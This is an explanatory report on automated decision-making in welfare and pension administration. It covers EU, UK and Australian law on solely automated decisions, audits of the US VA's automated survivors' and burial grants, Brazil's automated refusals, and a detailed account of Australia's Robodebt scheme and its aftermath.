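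The Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision making by government*, counted 46 permissions of this kind in Australian primary legislation. Some contain safeguards, and others only give authority. New permissions must meet a higher standard, set out in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which tells departments how to prepare legislation. The Office requires express authority before a system makes an administrative decision under an Act. It also expects transparency requirements and safeguards, and asks departments to consider whether a claimant can seek review when an official replaces the computer's decision.

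Critics want binding rules, partly because of Robodebt, an automated debt scheme that used simple calculations rather than modern AI. Santow and Sacher (2026) objected to a bill that would allow automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme with few safeguards. They wanted Parliament to specify which kinds of decision are safe to automate. In July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a common framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, is trying to legislate sooner with her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), but the government is unlikely to support it while it prepares its own rules.

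### What EU law means by "solely automated"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Granting or refusing a pension has legal effects, so disputes about such a decision are usually about whether it was based "solely" on automated processing.

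Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A caseworker who approves 200 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each file, and the agency would struggle to show that the caseworker did more than confirm the software's result.

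A solely automated decision is lawful under any of three exceptions:

1. It is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

Benefit agencies mainly need the second exception, and a national rule such as section 31a can supply the authorisation. Article 22 makes disability pensions harder to automate than old-age pensions because disability claims depend on health data, which the GDPR specially protects. An agency may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in either case. Consent is a weak basis here because a person who needs the money is hardly free to refuse.

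The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data. Without explicit consent, the agency needs both a legal or contractual basis for the decision and a substantial public interest. Section 2 of the 1998 Act could supply the legal basis, so the new law does not firmly reserve even disability decisions for people.

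The 2025 Act defines a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement. For decisions that don't use health data, the main protection now comes after the decision and often depends on the claimant asking for it, which makes it weak for the many people who never challenge a refusal.

### When a score is already the decision

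In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a machine produced a score and someone else made the formal decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency about the data behind her score, but it explained its method only in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret.

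SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions and only supplied information to lenders. In case C-634/21, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

One reason the judges read "decision" broadly was to avoid a gap in borrowers' protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

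This reasoning fits a benefit agency that calculates a score and uses it in-house less well, because the same body is responsible for both steps and the gap in legal protection is smaller. But the agency could still use a caseworker's signature to avoid Article 22, which is the kind of evasion the judges wanted to prevent. UK courts may consider the judgment but do not have to follow it.

#### A triage score

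Suppose Joan Petrak had applied in an EU country where software scored claims for their chance of success. If the score only ordered the queue and her caseworker could not see it, the caseworker would not draw on it in deciding her claim, so the grant or refusal would be a human decision.

But the software set her place in the queue without a person, so the dispute there would be about whether the wait affects her significantly enough. An extra week probably does not, but eight extra months without an income might, especially if she has no savings and loses her home. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle how serious the effect must be.

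If caseworkers see the scores and refuse 970 of every 1,000 low-scoring claims, that looks like the pattern in SCHUFA. It does not prove that they rely on the scores, because if the scores are accurate, careful caseworkers who ignored them would often reach the same result. The agency could test this by giving similar claims to some caseworkers without showing them the scores. If those caseworkers refused 960 of every 1,000, seeing the score would make little difference. If they refused 850, seeing the score would account for about 120 more refusals per 1,000, and it would be hard to deny that caseworkers draw strongly on the score.

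#### An evidence summary

An evidence summary with no score can influence a decision just as much as a score can, for instance if it leaves out the note on page 640 of Joan's records. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe the underlying problem as a legal structure that assumes a person makes the decision when a machine in fact directs it. They attribute the problem to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

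Even so, a summary fits the SCHUFA judgment less well than a score. The court considered a prediction about a person, which is a form of profiling, the GDPR's term for automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health or finances. A list of quotations from Joan's records selects evidence but does not obviously evaluate her. A summary with the line "can sit for six hours" does evaluate her, and a caseworker who copies that line into the assessment of her capacity draws strongly on it. VA's "Ready for Decision" label also goes beyond selecting evidence, since it expresses a conclusion about it.

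It is also harder to prove that a caseworker relied on a summary than on a score. An agency can compare scores with outcomes across thousands of claims, but for summaries it would need to know which original pages the caseworkers opened. Article 22 may therefore offer the least protection against summary software, which affects disability claims more than other software does.

### Should machines be allowed to grant but not refuse?

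One proposal is to let software grant a claim but leave every refusal to a person. The main laws discussed so far do not draw this line:

| Law | Grant with no person involved | Refusal with no person involved |
|---|---|---|
| PACT Act, section 701(b) | Conflicts with two principles | Conflicts with one principle |
| Social Code Book X, section 31a | Allowed if nothing calls for an official | Same condition |
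| Social Security Act 1998, section 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, section 6A | Allowed | Allowed |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Needs an exception | Needs an exception |

One of the principles in Section 701(b) is that employees should approve claims and grant benefits. VA's assurance that its evidence software "will not deny a claim" does not address that principle.

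A US rule for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, comes closer to the proposal. It concerns prior authorisation, which requires a patient's insurer to approve some treatments in advance. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, which advises Congress, recommends guidance to clarify that a person with appropriate expertise must review and authorise every denial on medical grounds and every approval of less than the patient requested, even if an automated system proposed the decision.

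One argument for letting software grant claims but not deny them is that a wrongful denial mostly harms the claimant, while a wrongful award is at first a loss to public funds, which can better absorb it. Denials also tend to require more explanation and more attention to evidence that may be missing. Software passes any claim it cannot grant to a caseworker, so nobody is denied a benefit until a person has considered the case.

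Caseworkers would also have more time for the remaining claims. If software grants 400 of 1,000 claims and the agency keeps the same staff, caseworkers can spend two-thirds more time on each of the other 600. This benefit disappears if the agency cuts staff in proportion, so claimants have a stake in the PACT Act's workforce principle.

Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* describes a simple system of this kind for winter heating payments. In August 2023, a computer checked whether a person met the criteria and, if so, made the award. Otherwise, it made no automatic award, and caseworkers handled manual applications. The payment is a fixed sum, so the software did not have to calculate each person's amount.

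#### A wrong grant can become a debt

Suppose software sets Joan's benefit at $1,800 a month when the correct amount is $1,500, and the agency notices after 14 months. She owes $4,200. If the agency withholds 10% of her correct benefit, she loses $150 a month for 28 months because of an error she could not reasonably have spotted. If she was never entitled to a benefit, the agency has nothing to withhold from, and she has to find the money elsewhere.

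Forgiving debts caused by the agency's own mistakes would protect claimants like her. It would also cost the public more, so the agency would need to check a sample of automated grants early. Without one of these protections, a grant-only rule postpones some of the risk from the day of the decision until a time when the claimant may have spent the money.

#### A partial grant is a partial refusal

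Walter Dunn, the veteran with high blood pressure, might receive a 10% rating when the evidence supports 20%. VA would record a grant but pay him less than it owes him each month. A late start date has a similar effect. The VA Office of Inspector General found automated grants to survivors with the wrong start date, and others that left out a supplement for surviving spouses who need a caregiver.

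MACPAC's approach compares the amount approved with the amount requested. That works for medical treatment, because a doctor may ask for 20 therapy sessions and the insurer may approve 12. Pension claimants usually ask for whatever the law gives them, so the agency has no requested amount to compare with the award. A benefit agency could instead limit automatic grants to cases with only one possible amount and start date. For other claims, software could start paying an undisputed minimum while a caseworker works out the rest.

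#### A low rank delays payment

Software can delay a claim even if it has no power to refuse it. If one claimant gets an automatic grant in a day and another waits seven months for a caseworker, the second receives no benefit in the meantime, just as if she had been refused. She may be worse off in one respect than someone who was refused, because a refusal comes with a letter and a right of appeal. In the Scottish system, people whom the automatic check missed had to apply manually, which they would do only if they knew they might qualify.

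Caseworkers may also assume that the remaining claims are weak once they learn that software has already granted the easy ones, even if the software stopped only because a document was missing or handwritten. An agency can reduce that risk by showing the caseworker why the software stopped. It can also tell the claimant that the claim has gone to a person and set a decision deadline that the claimant can enforce if nobody opens the file.

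## What happened when US survivors' benefits were granted without a person?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets software grant some claims for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly tax-free payment to the spouse, children or parents of a veteran whose death resulted from military service. Staff handle the rest. In April 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, published a review of one year of these automated grants. The available evidence supported most of them, but nearly every decision or letter broke a legal or procedural rule. A 2025 review by the office had found that software refused some burial payments that a person should have considered.

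### How the software grants a claim

Suppose Walter Dunn dies of a stroke and his death certificate lists high blood pressure as a contributing cause. VA was already paying him compensation for high blood pressure, so it had accepted that the condition was "service-connected", or linked to his military service. His widow, Ruth, applies for the monthly benefit, and software processes her claim:

1. It scans her application and the death certificate and extracts data from them.
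2. It applies fixed rules to decide whether she qualifies. One way to qualify is through a death from a service-connected condition, so the causes on the certificate have to match a condition in Walter's VA record.
3. If the claim satisfies every rule, the software writes the decision, sets up the payment and sends Ruth a letter.
4. If the claim fails a rule at any stage, the software passes it to staff at VA's pension centre in Philadelphia.

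In the traditional process, one caseworker gathers the evidence and another decides the claim. VA also requires one employee to implement a decision and another to authorise it. Several people would therefore have handled Ruth's claim, but an automated grant can reach her without anyone at VA reading the death certificate.

This is a rules-based system. VA's pension staff write the rules and its technology office turns them into code, so a mistake in a rule recurs until somebody corrects the rule.

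VA started automating these decisions around the end of 2019. Since 2014, it had been granting a related benefit without human involvement to survivors of veterans who had a total disability rating when they died. The inspectors left that benefit out of their review.

### What the inspectors found in 160 grants

The inspectors took two random samples of 80 claims each from the grants that the software made between September 2023 and August 2024. The first covered deaths that high blood pressure caused or contributed to, and the second covered deaths from other causes. The first group made up only about an eighth of the grants, but the inspectors gave it half the sample because early tests had suggested a higher risk of mistakes there. They then weighted the results by each group's share of the grants.

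| Defect | Cases among the 160 | Estimate for all 8,119 grants | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 | 7,969 |
| Decision lacked the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 | 7,881 |
| Letter omitted findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 | 7,020 |
| Internal summary listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 | 5,654 |
| VA paid the wrong amount or the wrong person | 9 | 418 | 189 |

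Because the inspectors found only nine payment errors, they reported a cautious minimum of 190 affected decisions, or 2% of the total, and $2.7 million. Their central estimates were more than twice as high, at 418 decisions (about 5%) and $6.7 million. These figures are uncertain, but the true share is probably higher than 2%, which is the bottom of the range.

The headline of WFDD's public radio report, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026), overstates the harm. Most of these survivors received a benefit that the evidence supported, but their letters explained it badly. The $2.7 million also includes underpayments, such as those caused by missing caregiver supplements.

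The inspectors sampled only grants, so they could not have found a wrongful denial. They also did not examine a matching sample of claims decided by staff. Their results therefore can't show whether people would have made fewer payment errors.

### The wrong kind of hypertension

The inspectors' main example of a wrongful award involved a veteran who died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic lung disease. *VA Computer System Paid Out Millions in Improper DIC Benefits* (Lostritto, 2026) reports that congestive heart failure and pulmonary hypertension contributed to the death. VA had not linked any of these conditions to military service, but it had accepted the veteran's ordinary hypertension as service-connected.

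Ordinary hypertension is high blood pressure in the arteries that supply the body. Pulmonary hypertension is a different condition that affects the arteries of the lungs. The software treated the two as the same and granted the claim, although VA would have needed a medical opinion to connect them. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims*, reports that approval took two days and the payments came to $22,692.

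A rule that looks for the word "hypertension" would make this mistake with every such certificate. VA could require an exact match instead, but the software would then stop at wording such as "hypertensive heart disease", and staff would have more claims to read. That extra work seems reasonable where a doctor's opinion might change the result. A tired caseworker could also confuse the two conditions, but that person or a colleague might notice the mistake.

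The survivor may not have to repay the money. According to Lostritto, VA cannot retroactively create a debt if the error was entirely its own and the recipient neither knew nor should have known about it. But VA can still propose to stop the benefit, so someone who has planned around the monthly payment could lose it because of an error VA made years earlier. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer interviewed by WFDD, warned that survivors have only a limited time to request a hearing if VA proposes this.

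### Why the letter matters after a grant

Ruth might not read her letter closely if it grants her claim. But federal law requires VA to tell her its favourable findings, which are the facts it accepted in support of the claim. These might be that Walter had qualifying service, that a service-connected condition contributed to his death, and that Ruth is his surviving spouse. The findings bind anyone at VA who later reviews the claim, unless they contain a "clear and unmistakable error".

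Suppose a caseworker reviews Ruth's award five years later and doubts that high blood pressure contributed to the stroke. If the letter records the finding that it did, Ruth can point to it, and the caseworker cannot stop the benefit merely by weighing the same evidence differently. Without that record, Ruth may not know she has this protection.

The automated letters had a section called "Findings of Facts", but it typically referred the survivor to a generic attachment setting out the legal conditions for the benefit, so Ruth could not learn which facts VA had accepted about Walter.

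The evidence lists were also poor. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, even though the software may have used other documents, such as proof of marriage. Letters used vague descriptions such as "The application" without giving the date VA received it. That date can affect when payments should start, so survivors need it to check whether VA has paid them for the right months.

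VA knew early on about the problem with the evidence lists, because an analyst reported it in the department's defect-tracking system in April 2020. Pension staff took no action, reasoning that the letter would list the application and the decision would list the death certificate. VA closed the report that month, and the inspectors found the same problem in grants made more than three years later.

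Other defects mattered less to survivors. For instance, putting the internal summary in the wrong order did not change what anyone received. The software also wrote short explanations of decisions when VA's manual required long ones, though caseworkers often did the same. VA dropped this requirement in March 2025, after the inspectors shared their findings. The inspectors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but noted that the software cannot identify cases that need a longer one.

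### What the quality checklist left out

VA checks samples of finished decisions, but it used different checklists for automated claims and claims decided by staff. For staff decisions, the reviewer had to consider whether the evidence summary was complete, whether VA had gathered the right evidence and whether the decision was appropriate. For automated claims, the reviewer mainly checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, and whether the benefit should have been granted.

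The automated checklist did not cover favourable findings, the details of the evidence list or the explanation, so a letter could lack all of them and still pass. Two other kinds of quality review, one after software updates and one aimed at known trends, also produced no recommendations for improving the automation during the year the inspectors examined.

VA argued that the checklists should never be identical, because the traditional one looks for variation between caseworkers that software does not have. This is fair, but the same uniformity makes a faulty letter easy to detect. About 88% of the letters lacked favourable findings, so a reviewer who checked two randomly chosen letters against the legal requirements would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one with the defect.

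Payment errors are harder to find because they depend on the details of each claim. To find them, an agency needs to check larger samples, and it may have to hire more reviewers as automation expands. Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans supports automation but told Nieberg that people may become complacent about it. If software decides 2,000 claims a day and a person can handle only 100, he said, the resources for checking have to grow as well.

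The inspectors looked at another 20 automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors. Twenty cases are enough to confirm a defect that affects most letters, but too few to judge how common wrong payments are. If 5% of grants contained a wrong payment, about a third of samples this small would include none.

### VA's partial disagreement

VA accepted only part of the recommendation to fix the automation, and maintained that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements". It argued that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings and does not say whether the decision or the letter must contain them. The findings appeared in neither document, which weakens that argument. VA's own pension staff had agreed with the inspectors about the evidence lists in March 2025 and about the favourable findings in May.

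VA also objected that the inspectors had not explained why claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The inspectors replied that they had reached no such conclusion and had sampled more of these claims only to test an early suspicion. Even so, separate error rates for these claims and the others would have helped the people who had to correct the rules.

VA's lawyers had advised in August 2022, a week before the PACT Act became law, that VA's principles on automation were aspirational and did not prevent it from paying certain survivors' benefits automatically. VA consulted the lawyers again after the inspectors criticised it for not disclosing these grants in its plan for Congress.

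VA planned to move to a new system, Smart Pension Automation, in April 2026 and to correct the letters by the end of October. In July 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations on the checklist and the legal consultation. Its recommendation to fix the automation was still open in August.

### Burial claims that should have gone to a person

VA also helps survivors pay for burial, a grave plot and transport of the veteran's remains. Software started processing these claims in April 2020, and by VA's figures the average processing time fell from 75 days in 2019 to 38 in June 2023. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) examined how accuracy changed.

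The inspectors sampled 150 claims that the software had completed between January 2023 and March 2024. They chose only claims with a funeral bill in the file, where transport costs were most likely to arise. They estimated that 83% of these claims contained an error and that 16% led to an underpayment, worth about $1.9 million in total. Because of how the sample was chosen, the 83% error rate does not apply to all burial claims. The software still handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances in the sample correctly.

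Transport went wrong in 79% of the claims. The software cannot read an itemised funeral bill, so it was supposed to decide the other two allowances and then pass the claim to a caseworker. The inspectors found that this often did not happen:

- In about 4,000 claims, the software refused transport costs that were due. One widowed spouse sent a bill and received a refusal in June 2023, and staff paid the $655 that September. VA had corrected all the errors of this type before the inspectors looked at the claims.
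- In about 1,300 claims, VA never paid the transport costs. A veteran's child had left the transport question blank but enclosed a bill showing $495. VA paid only after the inspectors pointed out the mistake, more than a year and a half after the claim.
- In about 4,700 claims, the letter did not contain a decision on transport at all.

Many of the refusals followed a law that widened eligibility for transport costs from January 5, 2023, two years after Congress passed it. Pension staff requested a software update in August 2022, but they and VA's lawyers overlooked part of the change until March 2023. VA updated the software's rules in August 2023. Staff then reviewed about 5,600 claims that the software might have wrongly refused, finishing in February 2024. The software kept applying the old rules until programmers changed them, whereas a caseworker could have followed a new instruction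 the day it arrived.

VA's own reviewers had noticed the problem with the letters in October 2022 and again a year later. VA still had not fixed it in December 2024, partly because pension staff compete with other VA programmes for the technology office's time. Improving quality review would not have solved this, because VA already knew about the defect.

#### A box marked "no"

One surviving spouse answered "no" to the form's question about responsibility for transport expenses but enclosed a bill that listed $735 for transport. The software could not read the bill, so it relied on the form, and VA paid nothing for transport. The inspectors estimated that about 900 claims had this contradiction, affecting up to $476,000.

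VA first said that it could not pay a claimant who had denied having the expense. But its manual was inconsistent, and staff in Philadelphia disagreed about what to do. One manager would have paid, because the bill showed the cost and the long form can confuse people. With human review, the result might have depended on which employee handled the claim, which is also unfair, but a caseworker could have phoned the claimant to ask about the expense.

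In December 2024 VA told its pension centres that a bill sent with the application could count as a claim, and it revised the manual in April 2025. It accepted both recommendations from the VA Office of Inspector General and requested three software changes, including one for cases where the form and the bill conflict. The Office closed the second recommendation in September 2025.

### VA's assurance covers a different benefit

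FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Robert Orifici, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that trained staff decide every disability claim and that AI and automation only support them. The survivors' grants are consistent with his statement because disability compensation goes to veterans themselves, as it did to Walter Dunn while he was alive. Ruth's monthly benefit and the burial payments are separate programmes with their own software.

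But a listener could easily think the assurance covered every benefit VA pays. Tom Barrett, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that VA needed quality checks to ensure that AI and automation always have "a human deciding", though VA had been granting survivors' benefits without a human decision for years. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which would make it harder to give the remaining work proper attention.

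### Brazil also refuses pensions automatically

Brazil's national social security institute, INSS, uses automation on a much larger scale and lets it refuse whole claims. According to INSS's *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), an internal audit, the system decided 543,419 claims for six types of benefit, including old-age and survivors' pensions, in the first half of 2025. It refused 280,231 of them, or 52%. Machine learning helps identify groups of similar claims suitable for automatic decisions, and software then applies configured rules to new claims that fit those groups.

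The auditors examined 261 automated refusals. In 110 of them (42%), the software refused the claim because of the applicant's answers, which conflicted with the attached documents or the official contributions record. These refusals may still have been correct, since the applicant might have failed another condition. But they resemble the American claim with the box marked "no" because the software relied on an answer that the file gave reason to question.

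Correio da Manhã (2025) reported that Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, found errors in 10.94% of automated refusals from January to May 2024 and in 13.20% of refusals by staff in 2023. A further 28.64% of the automated cases had inconsistencies that could lead to a wrongful refusal, according to Anota Manaus. The software's lower error rate does not show that it is more accurate on similar claims, because the periods differ and staff probably receive more difficult claims. If automated refusals in the first half of 2025 had the same 10.94% error rate, the software would have wrongly refused about 31,000 people.

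Pensions granted automatically in Brazil can be too low because the software ignores periods of work with unresolved problems in the record. Claimants may not learn that correcting the record would increase their pension. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the court gave INSS 180 days to change this by letting claimants receive the undisputed amount while formally notifying them of any problem whose correction could raise their pension.

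## What went wrong in Australia's Robodebt scheme?

The American and Brazilian systems decided new claims, whereas Robodebt pursued debts from people the government had already paid. Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. It calculated the debts using rules rather than machine learning. Most of the people it targeted had received working-age payments, such as support for students and job seekers, rather than pensions. But the department stopped most staff checks and applied a rule that had no basis in law, and a pension agency could make the same two mistakes.

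A Royal Commission, an independent inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

### What staff stopped doing

People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the department's payment service, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's income. For years, the department had compared these reports with what employers told the tax office, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A caseworker read the file and contacted the person, then asked the employer for dated income figures if the difference was still unexplained, as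 Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* describes.

Under Robodebt, the mismatch itself could become a debt. Once the system went online in 2016, it worked like this:

1. Software compared the tax office's figure with the income the person had reported.
2. If the two differed, a letter told the person to go online and confirm or correct the figure.
3. If the person did not reply, sent too little evidence or agreed with the figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given.
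4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any excess as a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department took the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Recipients now had to disprove a debt that nobody had properly investigated. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. The department left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online.

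Many people never saw the letters, which went to old postal addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In the 2015 trials only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the department could have expected the software to average the income of most people it wrote to. By late January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

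The expected savings depended on removing staff from the process. The government hoped to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its staff had previously reviewed that many files in a year.

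### How averaging created a false debt

Kylie Marsh, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the tax year on benefits. She correctly reports zero earnings for that time. Her tax record shows A$20,800 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her earnings of A$800 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

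Under a simplified income test, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each further dollar costs her 50 cents:

*benefit reduction per fortnight = 50% × (A$800 − A$100) = A$350*

*false debt = 13 × A$350 = A$4,550*

With the 10% penalty, the department demands A$5,005 from someone who owes nothing.

Replying to the letter might not help her. The website shows her employer's name and her earnings of A$20,800 for the year, for her to confirm. She does, because both are correct. The Royal Commission found that people confirmed such figures without any warning that the department would use their answer to average their income and raise a debt.

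Dan, another invented worker, earned A$800 in each of the 26 fortnights, drew benefit throughout and declared nothing. He does owe money, 26 × A$350, or A$9,100. His tax record shows the same A$20,800 as Kylie's. No calculation based on that number alone can tell the two apart, so someone has to find out when they earned the money.

Kylie would have had no debt if her employer had told the tax office exactly when she worked, because the software would then have spread her pay over the right 13 fortnights. But employers did not have to report dates more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have protected a casual worker whose pay varied from one fortnight to the next. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

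The software could also count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name across two records. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients had little chance of finding either kind of error.

### Five years of legal warnings

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received its first warning from its in-house lawyers in late 2014, before the scheme began. They pointed out that the law required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and were concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with that requirement. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then social services minister, that the plan would need new legislation, and he agreed that they should develop it. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the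 way the government assessed income would stay the same.

By January 2017 the press had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, the Department of Social Services obtained a new in-house opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" without citing any statute or case. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. The Ombudsman did not question whether averaging was legal, but ministers later cited the report as proof that it was.

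Recipients who could work out what had happened to them could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Justice Murphy of the Federal Court in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but continued to average other people's income. It did not appeal, although an appeal would have allowed a higher authority to settle the question. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not published, which made them easier to ignore.

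In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

Two Federal Court cases in 2019 changed the government's position. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt. The department chose to recalculate the debt as zero from other evidence, hoping to end the case, rather than defend the method and obtain a ruling. On the lawyers' suggestion, it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, who agreed in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

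On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, and recipients launched a class action the same day. Eight days later, in the second case, *Amato*, the government consented to a declaration that the debt was invalid. Murphy's 2021 judgment in the class action made a general declaration that debts were invalid where the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence of constant earnings.

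### Refunds, compensation and harm

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to both Murphy and another Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected and cancel the outstanding debts.

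These totals cover unlawful debts, which may not all have been false. Some people did owe money, and when the department recalculated their debts using better evidence, the new figure was sometimes at least as large as the amount it had collected.

Robodebt also caused harm that refunds could not undo. People told the court in 2021 about financial hardship, severe anxiety and the shame of being labelled welfare cheats. One mother said her son had died by suicide after the government demanded money she believed he did not owe. Beach referred to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt.

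The class action has produced two settlements:

| Settlement | Court approval | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | June 2021 | A$112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 eligible for compensation |
| Second | June 2026 | A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in costs | About 125,000 registered |

Evidence from the Royal Commission led to the second settlement. In 2021 Murphy had seen little to indicate that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers had never seen. Two recipients used them to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether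 it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The government reached a new agreement with them in 2025, before a court decided the allegation.

If Kylie had repaid her false debt, she could choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any further loss. People who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People in either group can instead ask for an individual assessment and may receive much more, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some bereaved relatives and partners who became ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to.

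The law firm administering the settlement expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and to start paying individual assessments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). Some victims will therefore wait more than eight years after the scheme ended to be paid. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, above the A$1.7 billion it had hoped to save.

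### Findings against officials

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but opened an inquiry in April 2025.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the 2015 proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison.

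It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the inquiry were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. Its findings still help explain why earlier checks failed. The scheme's reviewers had the authority to question it, but officials gave them false information.

### Would a person in each case have prevented the harm?

Under the old procedure, a caseworker would have asked Kylie's employer for dates, learned that she stopped work after 13 fortnights, and closed the file. According to IDM, the Royal Commission regarded the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm.

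The department tried a manual version of the process in 2015, before the online system started. According to OAIC's *Handling of personal information*, a compliance officer stayed involved throughout. But the rule had already changed to let staff raise a debt from the tax data if the person did not respond. A caseworker following that procedure could have written to Kylie, received no answer, divided A$20,800 by 26 and demanded the same A$4,550.

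The department hired large numbers of temporary staff after the online system failed, but averaging continued until November 2019. These employees mostly handled enquiries and could not change the use of averaging. Objecting to it was also difficult. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) reports on a public service inquiry that found senior leaders were intimidating and employees felt unable to raise risks.

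Tribunal members, by contrast, could reject the rule and did. Their decisions protected people with enough knowledge and confidence to appeal, but the department could ignore the reasoning in everyone else's case.

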